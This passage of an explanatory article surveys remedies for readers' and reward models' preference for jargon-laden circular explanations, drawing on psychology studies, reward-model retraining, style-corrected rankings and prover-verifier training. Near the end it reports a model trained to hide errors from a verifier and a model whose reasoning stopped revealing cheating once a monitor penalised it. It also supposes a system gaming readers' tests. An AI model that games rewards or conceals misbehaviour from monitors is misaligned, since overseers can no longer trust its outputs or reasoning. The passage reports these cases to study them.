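The most promising remedy for readers is to have them use the explanation. When people had to answer a question about a phenomenon or explain it themselves, the effect of jargon on their satisfaction with circular explanations fell by almost half. Retraining reward models on examples in which the answer with jargon is rejected reduced their preference for jargon to about the human level, but the models still often disagreed with people about which answers were better.

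A remedy can also weaken a cue without improving judgement. If it makes people more critical of every explanation, they will reject good ones along with empty ones. A wider gap between their ratings of good and empty explanations is a better sign of improvement.

### Expertise and coursework

*Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2019) reports a study of 580 people with graduate training in one of six sciences or in philosophy. Irrelevant content from a more basic science still raised scientists' ratings of bad explanations from outside their own field, but it had less effect within it. Knowing the subject therefore seems to reduce the effect more than general scientific training does.

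Graduate training takes years, so researchers have also looked at ordinary courses. Im, Cho and colleagues (2018) surveyed 99 trainee primary school teachers in South Korea at the start and end of a semester for *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy*. Fifty of them were taking a course in educational psychology. The students marked each of 59 statements about the brain as "correct", "incorrect" or "I don't know".

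Students on the course averaged 28.6 right answers at the start and 33.6 at the end, while the others stayed at about 27. But the course did not reduce belief in neuromyths, which are popular misconceptions about the brain. The textbook argued against the idea that children lose the ability to learn certain skills after a critical period, yet the share of students who believed it rose from 66 to 88 per cent. Part of the gain in right answers may have come from students who stopped answering "I don't know", which they could do without giving up any false belief.

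The comparison between the groups is weak because Im and colleagues did not assign students to the course at random and surveyed the control group three years later. The students also did not rate explanations, so the study is only indirect evidence about the seductive allure effect. Students did rate explanations in the 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, and irrelevant neuroscience still raised their ratings after a course in cognitive neuroscience.

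Another study from the University of Minnesota suggests that a little knowledge of neuroscience does not make people rely less on these cues. The university reports that people rated articles about education as more scientifically credible when the articles included irrelevant neuroscience with a brain image, even after the researchers controlled for people's knowledge of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience in words alone, or with a bar graph, had no such effect. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, in which wording has an effect and images add little, so the result needs replication.

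### The disposition to think things through

Some people enjoy and seek out effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Minahan and Siedlecki (2016) reported that this trait influences how people evaluate circular scientific explanations. But in experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience influenced careful thinkers about as much as other students, so people with this trait are not necessarily resistant to irrelevant detail.

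Need for cognition does not seem to protect people from cues that make statements easier to take in either. *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* reports five experiments on uninformative photographs and repeated statements. Need for cognition made very little difference to the effect of the photographs. There was some evidence that people with a higher need for cognition were more susceptible to repetition when they were given no warning. This may be because they think more about a statement when they first read it, which makes it easier to take in later.

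### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) developed a simple way to make people notice what they don't understand in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. People rated how well they understood devices such as a zip or a flush toilet, wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked, and then rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how someone could pick a cylinder lock, and gave another rating.

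People rated their understanding of devices lower after trying to explain how they worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence an illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures and the plots of films. People can easily check whether they know a capital by trying to recall it. But they may think they know how a device works because they are familiar with its parts or could work it out while looking at it.

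Later researchers have found the same drop in ratings for other topics. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people rated their understanding of political policies lower after trying to explain how the policies would work. Their opinions also became more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiment three times and again found the drop in understanding ratings, but not the change in opinions. People who discover that they cannot explain something may therefore keep their existing conclusions about it.

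### Questions and attempts to explain

Cruz and Lombrozo used both of these tasks to test whether people would find jargon less satisfying once they noticed a missing step. In one experiment, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and then rated it again. For the scented candles, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. Only the complete explanations contained the answers.

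Each person did this once for an explanation with added jargon and once for a plain one. About half the participants read circular explanations, and the others read complete ones. The table shows average satisfaction on a seven-point scale, calculated from the published estimates.

| Explanation | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Circular, plain | 2.86 | 3.05 |
| Circular, with jargon | 3.82 | 3.59 |
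| Complete, plain | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Complete, with jargon | 4.50 | 4.29 |

The question reduced the advantage of jargon in circular explanations from 0.96 to 0.54 points. But nearly half of that change came from higher ratings for the plain circular explanations, which had not improved. Satisfaction with explanations containing jargon also fell by about as much when they were complete as when they were circular.

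The question therefore did not clearly help people tell complete explanations from circular ones. When both contained jargon, complete explanations scored about 0.7 points higher both before and after the question. When both were plain, the gap narrowed from 1.43 to 1.19 points. This comparison is rough because nobody rated both complete and circular explanations, so people may have adjusted their standards to the kind they saw. People who had read jargon were also asked a question containing jargon, which may have been harder to answer and so lowered their ratings.

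In a second experiment, 512 people read and rated four circular explanations, two of them with added jargon. They then explained each phenomenon in their own words and rated the original explanations again. Satisfaction fell by 0.42 points for explanations with jargon and rose by 0.13 points for plain ones, so about half of the advantage of jargon disappeared.

Cruz and Lombrozo attribute the change to gaps that people noticed when they tried to explain the phenomenon. Consistent with this, people afterwards saw more gaps in the explanations with jargon, while their view of the plain ones hardly changed. But forgetting could produce a similar pattern. By the second rating, people had read three other explanations and written some of their own. If they only vaguely remembered the originals, their ratings of the two kinds would have moved closer together. A control group that rated the explanations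 twice, with an unrelated task in between, would have distinguished between these possibilities.

### Do people know how well they can explain something?

The 512 participants also predicted how good another person would think their explanation was. Before writing their explanations, they predicted scores about 0.8 points higher for phenomena they had read about in jargon. After writing, this difference shrank to about 0.2 points.

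Cruz and Lombrozo found jargon in only 22.3 per cent of the explanations that 374 people had written after reading jargon. They had excluded another 138 people who had, for example, copied an answer from the internet or refused to explain something. One of the researchers coded the explanations, and a second rater who did not know the conditions agreed on 92.7 per cent of a sample.

In a final experiment, 421 new participants rated these explanations. Those that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than explanations by people who had read a plain text. Those that dropped it scored 0.14 points higher, which could easily be chance. People who kept the jargon may have been more interested or had better memories, so the jargon may not be the only reason their explanations were rated higher.

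On average, people underestimated how highly others would rate their own explanations, whether or not they had read jargon. This contradicted Cruz and Lombrozo's preregistered prediction that people would overestimate the quality of their explanations after reading jargon.

The researchers then looked at a different measure, which they had not planned. They correlated people's predictions with the ratings their explanations received.

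| Explanation | Correlation before writing | Correlation after writing |
|---|---|---|
| Written after a plain text | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Written after jargon, which the writer dropped | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Written after jargon, which the writer kept | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Before writing, the correlation was not significant for people who later dropped the jargon, and Cruz and Lombrozo call this group "uniquely uncalibrated". That is too strong, because a correlation of 0.06 is not reliably lower than one of 0.15 or 0.16 with samples of this size. The improvement after writing is better supported, but it also occurred after plain texts, so it does not depend on jargon.

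Even the strongest of these correlations is weak. They also measure how well people predict other laypeople's ratings, and the raters preferred explanations that contained jargon. A writer could therefore predict the ratings accurately without knowing whether the explanation was good.

### Retraining reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead tried to stop reward models from relying on these cues. They started with training pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the losing answer in each pair to add the feature, and the researchers trained the reward model further on the new pairs, with the same answers winning as before. Because the answer with jargon always lost, the model should have learned to stop treating jargon as a sign of quality.

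This took between 500 and 1,000 new examples for each feature and no new human ratings. Averaged over the five features, the miscalibration rate fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the gap between the models' and people's skew rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table shows the changes for each feature.

| Feature | Change in skew rate (percentage points) | Change in miscalibration rate (95 per cent interval) |
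|---|---|---|
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | 3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | 4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Results clearly improved on both measures only for jargon and vagueness. The models had not preferred versions with exaggerated structure or flattery more than people did, so further training against those versions moved the models away from people's choices.

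After retraining, the models' skew rate for jargon fell from 47.5 to 21.7 per cent, close to people's 20.9 per cent. But the models still disagreed with the human majority on about a third of the pairs. A model that chose jargon 21.7 per cent of the time, in pairs picked at random, would disagree about as often (0.217 × 0.791 + 0.783 × 0.209 = 0.335). The retrained models therefore seem to have learned how often people prefer jargon, but not in which pairs. We would expect this from training examples in which jargon always loses. Some of the remaining disagreement may also come from the raters, who often disagreed with one another.

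Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o, with much the same instructions, to create both the training examples and the test pairs. The reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon, so they might do worse with jargon from another source. The corrections did little or no harm to the models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Training against jargon, length and vagueness together lowered those scores by about 0.9 per cent on average.

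Nobody used the corrected reward models to train a chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether a chatbot's answers would change. The method also works only for features that developers have thought of in advance. It could be extended to irrelevant neuroscience, for example, but developers would first have to suspect that such material raised the reward model's scores.

### Correcting comparisons for length and style

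Public rankings of AI models face the same problem, because a model can rise in a ranking by writing in a style that people or LLM judges like. The organisers can estimate how much the style contributed and subtract it. They add a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + weight × (style of A − style of B)

Suppose two models are equally strong, but one writes answers that are one standard deviation longer, and the weight for length is 0.25. The longer answers would win 56 per cent of comparisons. The uncorrected formula would rank the model that wrote them higher, while the corrected one would adjust for length and give both models the same strength.

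Chatbot Arena introduced a correction of this kind in 2024. *Does style matter?*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, reports that it adjusts for length and the amount of formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest weight, and some small models fell in the ranking after the correction. In Prolific's comparison of chatbots, by contrast, longer answers were slightly less likely to win, so a weight estimated on one platform may not apply to another.

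Dubois and colleagues (2024) made a similar correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Without the correction, a model's win rate could range from about 23 to 64 per cent depending on whether it was told to give short or long answers. With it, the range was about 42 to 52 per cent. The corrected ranking also agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on people's choices.

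These corrections take little extra work because they use existing comparisons. But they don't separate padding from useful detail, so if a better model's answers are longer because they explain more, the correction may remove part of a real advantage. Neither correction covers jargon. Both also change only the ranking, so the answers stay the same unless developers respond to the new scores.

### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

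Developers can also train a system to write answers that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) tested this with primary school maths problems. The paper first found that training a language model only to reach the right answer could make its solutions harder for people to check.

They then trained a smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct, and rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In other rounds, they trained the larger model to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, then used these to improve the verifier. A persuasive style that worked in one round would therefore become less useful in the next.

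During training, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful model's solutions but worse at judging those of the model trained to deceive. The method therefore made correct solutions easier to check, but it also produced a model that was good at hiding errors. The helpful model also solved fewer problems than one trained only on correctness.

Here, the helpful model earned a reward only when its answer was right, unlike the systems in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which received approval for wrong answers. The method therefore needs problems with known answers. It also may not remove irrelevant detail, since a needless technical sentence would reduce the reward only if it made the verifier less confident.

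Training against a weaker checker can also go wrong if the checker doesn't improve. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) used a weaker model to read a stronger model's reasoning on programming tasks, and penalised the stronger model when its reasoning revealed cheating. With enough of this training, the stronger model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

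### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ in cost and act at different points, so one may leave in place a problem that another addresses.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the subject | Years of training | Judgements outside the expert's field |
| A follow-up question or an attempt to explain | A few minutes for each explanation | About half of the effect of jargon, and the reader's lack of knowledge |
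| Retraining a reward model on rewritten answers | About 1,000 generated examples per feature | Features nobody has listed, and cases where the feature is useful |
| Correcting a ranking for length and style | A statistical analysis of existing comparisons | The answers themselves, and jargon |
| Training for answers a weaker checker can verify | Several rounds of training, and some accuracy | Questions without a known answer |

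The last three remedies would also not protect a reader who meets a circular explanation in a news article or a lecture. The easiest option for such a reader is to try explaining the matter themselves, which needs no outside help. This reveals a gap, but the reader still has to find a better explanation to fill it.

### Testing readers instead of asking them

Most of these remedies try to make ratings more accurate. Researchers can also measure what an explanation enables readers to do. For instance, the good explanation of the curse of knowledge is that people project their own knowledge onto others. A reader who understands this can work out that people who don't know a fact should underestimate how many others know it. The circular explanation gives no reason to expect this, with or without the sentence about the brain.

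If a technical sentence makes an explanation more satisfying, a rating will reflect that whether or not the reader has learned anything. On a test, the sentence can help only if it helps the reader find the right answer. To separate what readers learned from what they already knew, researchers also need a comparison group:

gain from an explanation = share of right answers among its readers − share among similar people who did not read it

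By this measure, an empty explanation should produce a gain of about zero, however satisfying people find it. A misleading one, such as Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's video with errors about force, could produce a negative gain.

Cruz and Lombrozo asked follow-up questions that had right answers, but they used them to change people's ratings, not to measure learning. Their experiments show that people became less satisfied with jargon, but those people may have learned nothing. People who read only a circular explanation could hardly have learned the mechanism from it, however long they thought about it.

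Tests also have weaknesses. A question that asks readers to repeat a number or a term measures only memory. Someone also has to write new questions for each explanation and check readers' answers. Researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in correct answers to a single question. Collecting such data for the tens of thousands of answers in a reward model's training set would be far more expensive than asking people which of two answers they prefer.

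Developers who rewarded a system for its readers' test scores would also have to hide the questions from it. Otherwise the system could learn to include the answers in its explanations, and readers would pass the test without being able to answer anything else.
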